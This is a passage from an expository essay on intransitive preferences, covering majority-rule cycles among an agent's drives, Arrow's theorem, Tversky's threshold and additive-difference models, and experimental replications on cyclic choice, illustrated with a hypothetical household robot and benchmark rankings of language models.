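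The economist Andreas Papandreou presented an experiment at the same 1952 meeting as May and came to the opposite conclusion. He offered 18 students bundles of four tickets to two kinds of event, such as three basketball games and one concert. In at least 704 of 810 cases, he could not reject a probabilistic form of transitivity. But if the students judged bundles only by the number of tickets of each kind, they were using two criteria, and two criteria can't produce a majority cycle. The result is therefore weak evidence against May.

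In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, a more recent experiment closer to May's subject, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners. They rarely showed cycles, and transitive models explained their choices better than models that allow intransitive preferences. The best model was also the most restrictive, strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if someone chooses X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time, they choose X over Z at least as often as they make either of those choices.

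Majority rule therefore looks like a poor general account of how people choose partners, though some people may sometimes use it. May concluded that researchers should stop asking whether preferences are transitive and instead ask, "Under what conditions does transitivity fail?"

### Muñoz against Temkin

The same example bears on an argument in ethics about what makes "better than" transitive. The philosopher Larry Temkin traces transitivity to what he calls the Internal Aspects View, on which a thing's value depends on its own features and not on what we compare it with. He thinks that if transitivity fails, it must be because a thing's value changes from one comparison to the next.

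Muñoz replies that "better than" can form a cycle even when values stay fixed. His example has three people who want different snacks, but the robot illustrates the point equally well. The value of X is (3,1,0) whether X is compared with Y or Z. The cycle comes from comparing these fixed values by majority. Temkin's conclusion therefore also depends on Muñoz's other requirement, that values fit on a single scale.

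Muñoz answers the objection that (3,1,0) is three values by comparing it to a restaurant review, which is a single answer even when it gives four stars for price and five for taste. A more serious objection is that majority rule is a bad way to judge value. It seems absurd to call an option better overall if it is slightly better in two ways and vastly worse in a third. Muñoz agrees, and uses majority rule only to show that fixed values aren't enough. He thinks threshold rules are more plausible.

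Another of his examples doesn't need a vote. Alan, Betty and Chico each exist in only two of three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Alan | Betty | Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | 5 |
| B | 5 | 20 | – |
| C | – | 5 | 20 |

The proof that a weighted sum never produces cycles assumes that every drive gives every option a number. If a drive has no number for some options, and the agent leaves it out of any comparison involving them, even an agent that adds can cycle. For example, suppose we compare two outcomes only by how they affect people who exist in both, and each pair of outcomes has only one person in common. A is better than B because of Alan, B is better than C because of Betty, and C is better than A because of Chico. Adding doesn't remove the cycle, because each comparison counts only one person.

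Muñoz also points out that we can redescribe majority rule in Temkin's terms by letting an option's value be the number of dimensions on which it beats the alternative. X is then worth 1 against Y and 2 against Z, so its value shifts with the alternative, but every verdict stays the same. Some philosophers would call these two descriptions of one theory. Muñoz doubts it, because he thinks a theory of value should have one dimension for each distinct way a thing can be good. In a robot, the two descriptions could correspond to different machinery, but an observer who saw only its choices couldn't tell which machinery it had.

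### A majority with only one drive

Temkin also published an example with three dice, which Muñoz treats as a relative of Condorcet's paradox:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2 |
| B | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 |
| C | 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Rolling two dice together gives 36 equally likely results. A beats B in 18 and loses in 15, B beats C in 14 and loses in 13, and C beats A in 18 and loses in 15. The rest are ties. A gambler who always picks the die more likely to win will have cyclic preferences, even if money is all the gambler wants. The majority here is among possible rolls, not drives. A gambler who went by the average roll would prefer A, at 4, and be indifferent between B and C, at about 3.67 each.

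People sometimes behave like the first gambler. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a similar paradox and had people choose between them. They found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on random but transitive choice. So even a cycle that comes from something like a majority vote doesn't show that the agent has several drives.

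### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule uses only the order in which each drive ranks the options. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has some serious defect. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate the theorem for measures that rank AI models, and it applies equally to drives. With at least two drives and three options, no rule that works from rankings alone can meet all of these conditions:

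- It accepts any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If every drive prefers one option to another, so does the agent.
- No single drive always gets its way.
- The verdict on two options depends only on how each drive ranks those two.

Majority rule with an odd number of drives fails only the requirement of a transitive ranking.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a fixed weighted sum, for the same reason that Steedman and Krause's doesn't. Suppose the robot's clean-floors drive comes to value X at 30 instead of 3. It already ranked X first, so no drive's ranking changes, and neither do the votes. But the robot's equally weighted total for X rises from 4 to 31, which moves X from last place to first. A rule that uses only rankings can't respond to this change. The sum still compares X with Y without using Z's values, so it keeps the appealing part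 of the last condition.

But adding drives together requires a common scale, and Arrow, whom Muñoz quotes, thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The robot's drives share a scale by stipulation. Voting would have an obvious appeal for drives that didn't.

An agent without a common scale can also avoid cycles by averaging each option's ranks, at least when the set of options is fixed. Each of the robot's three options ranks first for one drive, second for another and third for the last, so all three tie. But the order of two options can depend on which others are available. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on a history test by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity, and Claude 3 Opus placed above GPT-3.5. When they added a sixteenth model, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 placed above Claude 3 Opus, although nothing about either had changed. They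 found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

When only two options are available, averaging ranks is equivalent to a majority vote, as rescaling was. The robot would therefore rank X, Y and Z equally when offered all three, but its preferences would cycle when a tester offered them in pairs.

Majority rule can also avoid cycles if the drives' rankings happen to be *single-peaked*. This means that the options can be put in a line so that each drive has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With three options, this requires that at least one of them is never ranked last. The robot's rankings don't meet this condition, because each of its options is some drive's least favourite.

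Majority rule can avoid a cycle even when drives disagree a good deal. In one of Gordienko and colleagues' examples, a different model ranks first on each of accuracy, speed and brevity, but the older version of GPT-4 never ranks last. By majority, the older GPT-4 ranks first, GPT-3.5 second and the newer GPT-4 third.

### Language models in a circle

Gordienko and colleagues took their data from HELM, a public collection of language model evaluations, which includes a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. All the models are several generations old by now. On the formal logic exam, three of them performed as follows:

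| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Someone who compared the models in pairs and always switched to the one that was better on a majority of these measures would never settle on one.

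Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of models and measures, so this count doesn't show that cycles are common. In a separate analysis of preselected sets of three models and three measures, majority rule gave a transitive ranking 98.3% of the time.

How often the ranking is transitive depends on which measures are used. Across model sets of various sizes, three measures of accuracy always gave a transitive ranking. Two measures of accuracy and one of efficiency did so 99.9% of the time, but one of accuracy and two of efficiency did so only 81% of the time.

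### How often a majority agent would reveal itself

Suppose we test an agent that decides by majority, without knowing that it does. How soon should we expect to see a cycle?

Take three drives that each rank three options in a random order, independently of one another. Whatever order the first drive has, say XYZ, a cycle requires the other two to have YZX and ZXY, one each. Those are 2 of the 36 possible combinations, so a random triple of options cycles with probability 1/18, or about 5.6%. Embar and Zeilberger (2022), in *Counting Condorcet*, compute the number of cyclic combinations for larger odd numbers of voters, which we can read as drives:

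| Drives | Chance that a triple cycles | Chance of no cycle in 50 separate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| 11 | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 199 | 8.7% | 1.0% |

The chance of a cycle levels off at about 8.8% as the number of drives grows, so going from three drives to thousands less than doubles it. The number of cycles would therefore be a poor guide to the number of drives, even if we knew that the agent took votes.

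The last column assumes that the triples have no options in common and that the agent always votes the same way. Fifty such triples without a cycle would be fairly good evidence against a majority vote among three independent drives, which would produce this result only about 6% of the time. An agent that adds its drives would produce it every time, so the result favours adding over voting by about 17 to 1. It doesn't distinguish one drive from several added together, because the adding robot's single-drive twin would also produce no cycles.

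Testing fifty separate triples takes 150 comparisons, but there are quicker tests. Comparing every pair from a set of nine options takes only 36. In Gordienko and colleagues' random baseline for three measures, a set of that size contains a cycle about 86% of the time. With five options, which take ten comparisons, the figure is 32%.

Larger menus also make a majority agent less likely to have a best option. Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner for Uniformly Random and Independent Voter*, cites results by Robert May and Lisa Sauermann on the chance that one candidate beats all the others. With three voters and many candidates, that chance shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of candidates. Four times as many options would make the agent about half as likely to have one that beats all the others.

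These figures assume independent drives, but real drives are often related. A drive for clean floors and a drive for tidy shelves would agree on many options. Suppose that on half of all triples, two of the agent's three drives rank the options identically. Those two then outvote the third, so the agent can't cycle on those triples. The overall rate falls from 1/18 to 1/36, and the chance of seeing no cycle in fifty triples rises from 6% to 24%. At the rate in the language model data, where 1.7% of three-model comparisons cycled, that chance would be 43%.

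Opposition between drives can have the same effect. If two of three drives always rank the options in exactly opposite orders, their votes cancel and the third drive decides every comparison.

In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) prove a general version for three options and a very large number of voters. Random, independent rankings give the highest possible rate of cycles, unless the population the voters come from already has a cyclic majority. The result can fail when there are few voters. In a variant of one of their examples, each voter has a one-half chance of ranking the options ABC and a one-quarter chance each of CAB and BCA. Three such voters produce a cycle whenever their rankings all differ, which happens about 19% of the time.

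A tester who knows what the drives are can build a triple instead of relying on random ones. As May did with his partners, the tester can make each option best by one criterion, second by another and worst by the third. An agent that gives three drives equal votes and applies majority rule without error will cycle on the first such triple, however closely its drives agree about everything else.

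## Thresholds and Tversky's experiments

The candidate in the dean's office cycled because of a threshold, under which a $500 difference in salary didn't count but a $1,000 one did. Strict priority, in which one drive always comes before another, never produces cycles, though it is easy to confuse with a threshold and blame for the cycle.

### Strict priority

A strict *lexicographic* rule ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. It compares two options on the main drive and uses the next drive only if their scores on the main drive are exactly equal.

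Suppose the household robot compares options on clean floors first, uses quiet only to break ties, and has preferences that form a loop. Each step leads to an option the robot prefers, so the clean-floors number never falls. It also can't rise, because it must end where it started, so every option in the loop has the same number for clean floors. The robot must therefore choose on quiet at every step. But then the quiet number would rise at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any number of further drives.

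With finitely many options, a fixed weighted sum can reproduce strict priority. The robot's component utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 4, so weights of 25, 5 and 1 are enough, because one point of clean floors adds 25 while quiet and battery together add at most 24. The totals are 80 for X, 17 for Y and 54 for Z, which gives the order X, Z, Y, as strict priority does.

This no longer works if clean floors and quiet can each take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose every option had a score. At each level of cleanliness, perfect quiet would score higher than no quiet, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of cleanliness can't overlap, because a cleaner option always scores higher. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more levels of cleanliness between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.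 *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) cites the general condition that a preference has a numerical score only if some countable set of options is dense in its ordering.

This robot's preferences contain no cycle, even though the loop proof for scores doesn't apply to it. Giving each option a score guarantees transitive preferences but isn't necessary for them.

### Ignoring small differences

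Cycles become possible when an agent treats small differences on its main drive as ties. Tversky called this threshold rule a *lexicographic semiorder*, and illustrated it with three options, where ε is the largest difference the agent ignores:

| Option | Main drive | Second drive |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

On the main drive, x and y differ by only ε, so the second drive decides and the agent prefers x to y. For the same reason, it prefers y to z. But x and z differ by 2ε on the main drive, which is more than the threshold, so the agent prefers z to x. If it trades z for y and then y for x, it ignores a loss of ε on the main drive each time, but it counts the full 2ε when it compares x with z.

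The rule can be reasonable in each comparison. Tversky describes an employer who cares much more about intelligence than experience, but knows that intelligence tests are imprecise. The employer treats applicants within 3 IQ points of each other as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. Tversky also describes a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089 and adds power steering for $78, a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, because each seems cheap next to the price of the car. With every accessory added, the car costs $2,593, and the buyer may decide that the extras aren't worth $504 and prefer the basic car.

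With two drives and three options, the threshold rule produces a cycle only if the drives rank the options in exactly opposite orders. On the main drive, the middle option must also be within the threshold of both others, while the top and bottom options must be further apart than the threshold. No two of the robot's drives rank X, Y and Z in opposite orders. So although these options made it cycle under majority rule, they can't if it applies a threshold to one drive and uses another to choose between options within that threshold.

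Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, invents the word "ertnog" for a relation of this kind. If two objects differ in height by two inches or more, the taller is more ertnog; otherwise, the heavier is. Suppose A is 70 inches tall and weighs 180 pounds, B is 71 inches and 170 pounds, and C is 72 inches and 160 pounds. A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because in each pair the heights differ by only one inch and the first object is heavier. But C is two inches taller than A, so C is more ertnog than A. Each verdict depends only on the heights and weights of the two objects, so the cycle can occur without anything's value changing between comparisons. Handfield uses this example against Temkin, as Muñoz used majority rule.

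Handfield also defines "fleepish", which uses the same threshold but ignores weight. One object is more fleepish than another if it is at least two inches taller, and otherwise the two are unranked. C is more fleepish than A, and B is unranked against both. This relation is always transitive, so a threshold alone doesn't cause a cycle. The cycle appears when a second drive ranks the pairs that the threshold leaves unranked.

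### How often a threshold agent cycles

An agent could use a threshold rule for a long time without showing a cycle. Suppose each option's values on the two drives are drawn independently and uniformly from a range, and let *t* be the threshold as a fraction of that range. For thresholds up to half the range, the gaps on the main drive fit the pattern with probability 3*t*² − 4*t*³. The second drive then has a one-in-six chance of ranking the three options in the opposite order.

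| Threshold, as a share of the range | Chance that a triple cycles | Chance of no cycle in 50 separate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 80% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 48% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 12% |

Cycles become rarer again when the threshold exceeds half the range. Small thresholds also rarely produce cycles, so finding none in fifty random triples is very weak evidence against a small threshold, though it would count against a majority vote. Tversky likewise thought that researchers were unlikely to detect consistent violations of transitivity unless a model guided their choice of options. He thought this might be one reason earlier experiments had found none, so he used the threshold rule to design his own.

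### The gambles

Tversky's first experiment used five gambles. Each paid a fixed amount with a certain probability and otherwise paid nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card showed the payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Small differences in the odds were therefore harder to judge than small differences in payoff. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences in odds and choose the higher payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

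Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a preliminary session, where they chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and between a and e. Tversky invited back the eight who preferred the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember, and the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

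Student 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

Since nobody answered the same way every time, Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it. All the violations ran in the predicted direction, whereas random choices would have produced cycles in both directions. Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five students and the threshold rule for only one.

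The students didn't notice their cycles. One of them described the threshold rule almost exactly, explaining that the higher payoff was better when the odds were close and the better odds were preferable otherwise. Asked whether this could make choices intransitive, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky also tested 36 other students on three sets of gambles in a single session. With the original gambles, 13 met the screening criterion. When he doubled the steps between the odds, 6 did, and when he made the steps between the payoffs smaller, 8 did. How transitive the group appeared therefore depended on how far apart the options were.

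This report treats payoff and odds as separate drives, although a student who wanted only money could have considered both. Tversky saw the threshold rule as a shortcut that usually comes close to a person's true preferences but fails on options designed to exploit it.

### The college applicants

In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose which of two hypothetical applicants to admit to college. A chart showed each applicant's percentile rank for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most, but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Applicants with higher intellectual ability always had lower scores on the other two measures.

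The students first compared all 45 pairs from a set of ten applicants. Tversky kept the 15 students who mostly ignored small differences in intellectual ability but followed large ones. He estimated each student's threshold from these answers, sorted the students into four groups, and built a new set of five applicants for each group. Neighbouring applicants differed in intellectual ability by less than the group's threshold, and those furthest apart differed by more. For the group with the smallest threshold, neighbours differed by 3 points.

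About two weeks later, the students compared each pair from their new set three times. They chose the less intellectually able applicant in 140 of 180 choices between neighbouring applicants, but in only 2 of 45 choices between the two at the extremes.

Overall, 30.7% of triples were intransitive. Tversky expected 19.9% if the students' underlying choice probabilities satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and 30.2% if they followed the threshold rule. Some triples would be intransitive by chance even under weak stochastic transitivity, because with only three repetitions, two unusual answers can reverse a majority. The observed rate differed significantly from 19.9% but not from 30.2%.

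In both experiments, Tversky tested only people he had selected because they seemed likely to cycle. He selected them using separate choices, so the screening didn't bias the later test of any one student, but five students out of eight is not an estimate of how common cycles are. Ten of the original 18 never took the main test, and some of them may have used a threshold rule with a threshold that these gambles didn't suit. Tversky wanted to find out whether reliable cycles could be produced at all, and said he wasn't asking whether people are transitive in general.

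### Switching between orders

In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that there was little evidence for intransitive preferences in Tversky's data or anyone else's. Their argument was based partly on a statistical error in Tversky's analysis that Iverson and Falmagne had pointed out in 1985. Weak stochastic transitivity sets limits on the choice probabilities but doesn't specify their exact values. When the data fall outside those limits, the best-fitting transitive probabilities lie on the boundary, and the standard significance test that Tversky used is invalid. With a corrected test, Iverson and Falmagne found a significant violation for only one of the eight students.

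Their other objection was that someone can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an academic adviser who always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer. The adviser teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. From nearest to farthest, the three meeting places are ABC from one building, BCA from another and CAB from the third. Over many weeks, the adviser chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. These proportions form a cycle, even though the adviser's only drive is to walk less and the adviser's order is transitive every day.

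This is Condorcet's paradox again, with days in place of voters. The household robot would produce the same proportions if each of its three drives alone determined its choices a third of the time. Chawla and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that language models mix several rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different condition, the *triangle inequality*, which anyone who only switches between transitive orders must meet. Whenever such a person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, they also prefer X to Z. If they choose X over Y 90% of the time and Y over Z 90% of the time, they must hold both preferences at once at least 80% of the time, and so choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. In general, the chance of choosing X over Z must be at least the sum of the other two chances minus 1.

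Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of these limits, but Regenwetter and colleagues counted only student 3's violations as significant. That student chose c over d 95% of the time and d over e every time, but chose c over e only 80% of the time, below the minimum of 95%.

They also repeated the experiment with 18 students, without screening them, and raised the payoffs to 2007 prices. They added a set of cash gambles with equal average winnings and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Only two of the 54 sets of answers violated the triangle inequality significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce, and both came from the same person.

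### Allowing for mistakes

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) argues that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality is a reliable test of transitivity. The first can fail when someone switches between transitive orders, and the second can fail when someone with a single transitive order makes mistakes. Suppose a person always prefers X to Y to Z, but because of mistakes chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% and X over Z 70%. This violates the triangle inequality, which requires them to choose X over Z at least 80% of the time.

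Cyclic preferences can also pass both tests. Suppose someone's preferences follow the cycle X over Y over Z over X a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and the order XYZ the rest of the time. They choose X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z two-thirds of the time each, as someone with transitive preferences might, although their preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time.

Birnbaum solves this by asking each question twice in the same short session. He assumes that a person's real preferences don't change within a session, so any disagreement between the two answers must be a mistake. If a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the two answers will disagree 18% of the time, because they disagree only when exactly one of them is a mistake. Birnbaum can therefore calculate the error rate for each question from how often its two answers disagree. He then uses the combinations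 of answers in each session to work out how often the person's real preferences were cyclic.

Birnbaum tested 22 people with this method, asking each question twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed signs that their preferences changed between sessions. He also reports that people's answers aren't independent of one another, including in the data of Regenwetter and colleagues, whose tests assume independence.

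Birnbaum used gambles like those of Butler and Pogrebna, which resemble Temkin's dice. His results support the claim that individuals can have cyclic preferences, but they don't test Tversky's threshold explanation.

### Thresholds or trade-offs

In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues tested that explanation on Tversky's gamble data and four replications, using two models that can both produce cycles. In the threshold model, the chance of choosing the higher payoff stays constant up to some distance between the gambles, then jumps to another constant. In the trade-off model, the log odds of choosing the higher payoff change by the same amount with each step between the gambles, as they might if people weighed the difference in payoff against the difference in the chance of winning.

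Student 1's choices illustrate the difference. The table shows the percentage of the time the student chose the higher payoff, averaged over all pairs the same distance apart, and each model's best fit.

| Steps apart | Student 1 | Trade-off model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

The student's preference for the higher payoff faded gradually, which fits the trade-off model better than the threshold model. Ranyard and colleagues found that the trade-off model was better for five of the six students whose choices had violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the threshold model was better for one. However, their threshold model keeps the threshold fixed. If a student's threshold varied from one choice to the next, the preference would also fade gradually, so the comparison is stronger evidence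 against a fixed threshold than against thresholds in general.

Using more accurate methods than Iverson and Falmagne had, Ranyard and colleagues also found that weak stochastic transitivity fits poorly for three of Tversky's eight students, up from one in the earlier count. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well whole models predict the data, finds strong evidence against it for six.

Three of the replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues, tested everyone, so their results don't depend on Tversky's kind of screening. Across the three, a model with cyclic majorities had the most support for 31 of 77 people. For 19 of those 31, the best model also violated the triangle inequality, so switching between transitive orders would not explain their choices. None of the 19 came from the Regenwetter study, which provides the weakest evidence for cycles of all the replications.

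The cycles were also fairly predictable. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used people's choices in a preliminary session or a separate set of trials to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. The later choices strongly supported a model with such violations for 20 of the 29 people the researchers expected to cycle, but for only 5 of the 31 they didn't expect to.

There is now fairly good evidence that some people make repeatable cyclic choices between gambles designed to produce them. It is less certain how many of those people have cyclic preferences at any one moment, because Ranyard and colleagues didn't test a model in which people both switch between transitive orders and make mistakes. Birnbaum's method allows for both, but he applied it to different gambles. The evidence for Tversky's threshold rule is weaker than the evidence for the cycles. Most people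 who cycled seem to have weighed differences in payoff against differences in odds instead of ignoring one of them, and Tversky had already proved that choosing by adding up such differences is transitive only in special cases.

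## Adding up transformed differences

Weighing a difference in payoff against a difference in odds is an example of what Tversky calls the *additive-difference model*. An agent that follows this rule compares two options on one drive at a time. For each drive, it takes the difference uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B) and passes it through a function fᵢ, which determines how much a difference of that size counts. Then it adds up the results:

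f₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + f₂(u₂(A) − u₂(B)) + … + fₙ(uₙ(A) − uₙ(B))

The agent prefers A if the total is positive, prefers B if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. Tversky requires each function to be continuous and strictly increasing, so a larger advantage always counts for more. A disadvantage must count as much as an advantage of the same size, so fᵢ(−d) = −fᵢ(d).

If every function multiplies the difference by a constant weight, the total equals S(A) − S(B), and the agent makes the same choices as one with a fixed weighted sum, even though it never scores a whole option. Tversky expected people to score whole options when the options appear one at a time, as when each political candidate gives a speech covering every issue. He expected people to compare options drive by drive when the issues come up one at a time and every candidate responds.

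Comparing options one drive at a time is often easier. It takes less effort to judge which of two applicants is more intelligent than to judge how intelligence and emotional stability combine in each. A house buyer can decide that the differences in style and location cancel out, and then consider only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

### Cubing the differences

Suppose the household robot cubes each difference before adding.

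| Comparison | Clean floors | Quiet | Battery | Sum of differences | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X minus Y | 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 27 − 8 − 8 = 11 |
| Y minus Z | −2 | 3 | −2 | −1 | −8 + 27 − 8 = 11 |
| Z minus X | −1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | −1 − 1 + 64 = 62 |

The robot prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Each drive's differences still add up to zero around the loop, but their cubes don't. For the clean-floors drive, for example, the cubes are 27, −8 and −1, which add up to 18.

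Majority rule ignores the size of each difference, and a threshold rule ignores small differences. The cubing robot takes every difference and its size into account, and a large enough gain on one drive can always make up for losses on the others. Tversky points out that most earlier explanations of intransitive choice assumed that people discard some relevant information, whereas this rule can produce intransitive choices without discarding any.

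The cycle also runs in the opposite direction from the majority cycle on the same three options. Cubing exaggerates large differences, while voting makes all differences count equally. We can move between the two by raising the size of each difference to some power and keeping its sign:

| Power | X against Y | Y against Z | Z against X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Cycle: Y over X over Z over Y |
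| 0.25 | −1.06 | −1.06 | −0.59 | Cycle: Y over X over Z over Y |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | Order: Z, Y, X |
| 1.5 | −0.46 | −0.46 | 6 | Order: Z, Y, X |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 | Cycle: X over Y over Z over X |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 62 | Cycle: X over Y over Z over X |

With a power of 0, every difference counts as 1, so the robot takes a majority vote. If the power is very high, the largest difference decides almost every comparison.

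In a threshold rule, the main drive's function stays at zero up to the threshold, then jumps to a value too large for the other drive to offset. Votes and thresholds are only limiting cases of Tversky's rule, because their functions have flat stretches and jumps, while his must be continuous and strictly increasing. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002), in *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement*, note that strictly increasing functions rule out any threshold of perception on a drive. A version of the rule called the *weak additive difference model* allows flat stretches.

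### Tversky's theorem

Tversky proved exactly when an agent that follows this rule has transitive preferences:

- With three or more drives, they are transitive if and only if every function is linear, meaning that fᵢ(d) = tᵢd for some positive constant tᵢ.
- With two drives, they are transitive if and only if the functions match after rescaling, meaning that f₁(d) = f₂(td) for some positive constant t.
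- With one drive, they are always transitive.

Only drives on which the options can differ count towards these numbers. Transitivity here also covers indifference.

An agent with one drive has only one difference to transform. The function preserves the sign of that difference, so the agent always prefers the option with the higher component utility.

### Two drives

Suppose the functions match, so that f₁(d) = f₂(td), and A is ahead of B by *a* on the first drive and behind by *b* on the second. The agent prefers A when f₂(ta) is greater than f₂(b). Because f₂ is increasing, this happens exactly when ta is greater than b. An agent that gave the drives fixed weights of t and 1 would make the same choice, so no cycle is possible. For example, a robot that cares only about clean floors and quiet can cube the differences before adding them and still make the same choices as if it had added the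 original differences.

To prove the converse, suppose the agent's preferences are transitive and a gain of *a* on drive 1 exactly offsets a loss of *b* on drive 2, so f₁(a) = f₂(b).

1. Let the agent make this trade *n* times in a row. It is indifferent to each trade, so by transitivity it is indifferent to all of them together, and f₁(na) = f₂(nb).
2. Now divide the original trade into *n* equal parts. If a gain of a/n were too small to offset a loss of b/n, it would offset some smaller loss *c*. After *n* such trades, a gain of *a* would offset a loss of *nc*, which is less than *b*. But a gain of *a* offsets a loss of *b*, and a larger loss always counts for more, so this is impossible. The same argument rules out a gain of a/n that is too large.
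3. Together, these steps show that f₁(ma/n) = f₂(mb/n) for every fraction m/n within the functions' range. Since the functions are continuous, the same holds for the numbers between the fractions. With t = b/a, this means that f₁(d) = f₂(td).

A robot fails this condition if it compares options by adding the difference in clean floors to the cube of the difference in quiet. Suppose three options have component utilities of (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0), with clean floors listed first. The robot is indifferent between (0,2) and (1,1), and between (1,1) and (2,0), because a difference of 1 counts as 1 on either drive. But it prefers (0,2) to (2,0), because a difference of 2 counts as 8 for quiet and only 2 for clean floors.

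This violates transitivity but is not yet a preference cycle. It becomes one if we raise the middle option's clean-floors number to 1.1 and the last option's to 2.2. The robot now prefers (1.1,1) to (0,2) and (2.2,0) to (1.1,1), by 0.1 each time, but still prefers (0,2) to (2.2,0), by 5.8. A small enough adjustment can turn any such chain of ties into a cycle, as long as the adjusted numbers stay within the scale.

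Tversky's gambles also had only two dimensions. Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted a simplified additive-difference model to six replications of his experiment. Depending on its parameters, the model can produce transitive or intransitive choices, and it fitted most people's choices very well. Many of the transitive patterns matched a rule that uses only one dimension. Those people may well have shown no cycles because they used a single criterion, but two criteria with matching functions would also have produced transitive choices.

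### Three drives

With three drives, matching functions are no longer enough to guarantee transitive preferences. If preferences are transitive, the two-drive result applies to any pair of drives when the options differ only on that pair. We can therefore rescale the drives so that they all share one function, f.

Take two positive differences *s* and *t*, small enough to stay within the function's range, and choose *r* so that f(r) = f(s) + f(t). Then consider three options whose differences are as follows:

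| Comparison | Drive 1 | Drive 2 | Drive 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | s | t | −r | f(s) + f(t) − f(r) = 0 |
| B minus C | −s | s | 0 | −f(s) + f(s) = 0 |
| A minus C | 0 | s + t | −r | f(s + t) − f(r) |

The agent is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C. By transitivity, it must also be indifferent between A and C, so f(s + t) = f(r) = f(s) + f(t).

The function f must therefore give the same result whether we add two differences before or after transforming them. Multiplying a difference by a whole number or fraction then multiplies its transformed value by the same amount. Continuity extends this to every other number, so f is a straight line through zero. Undoing the rescaling gives each drive its own constant weight, which makes the rule a fixed weighted sum. With more than three drives, we can use the same argument and keep the remaining drives equal.

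A robot that cubes differences before adding them can have preference cycles because a gain of 1 on each of two drives counts as 2, while a gain of 2 on one drive counts as 8. With only two drives, it never weighs two gains against one loss, so this inconsistency doesn't affect its choices.

### States instead of drives

As with Temkin's dice, an agent that wants only money can have cyclic preferences if it compares gambles state by state. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in *Nontransitive Preferences*, describes four gambles whose prizes depend on which of four equally likely states occurs:

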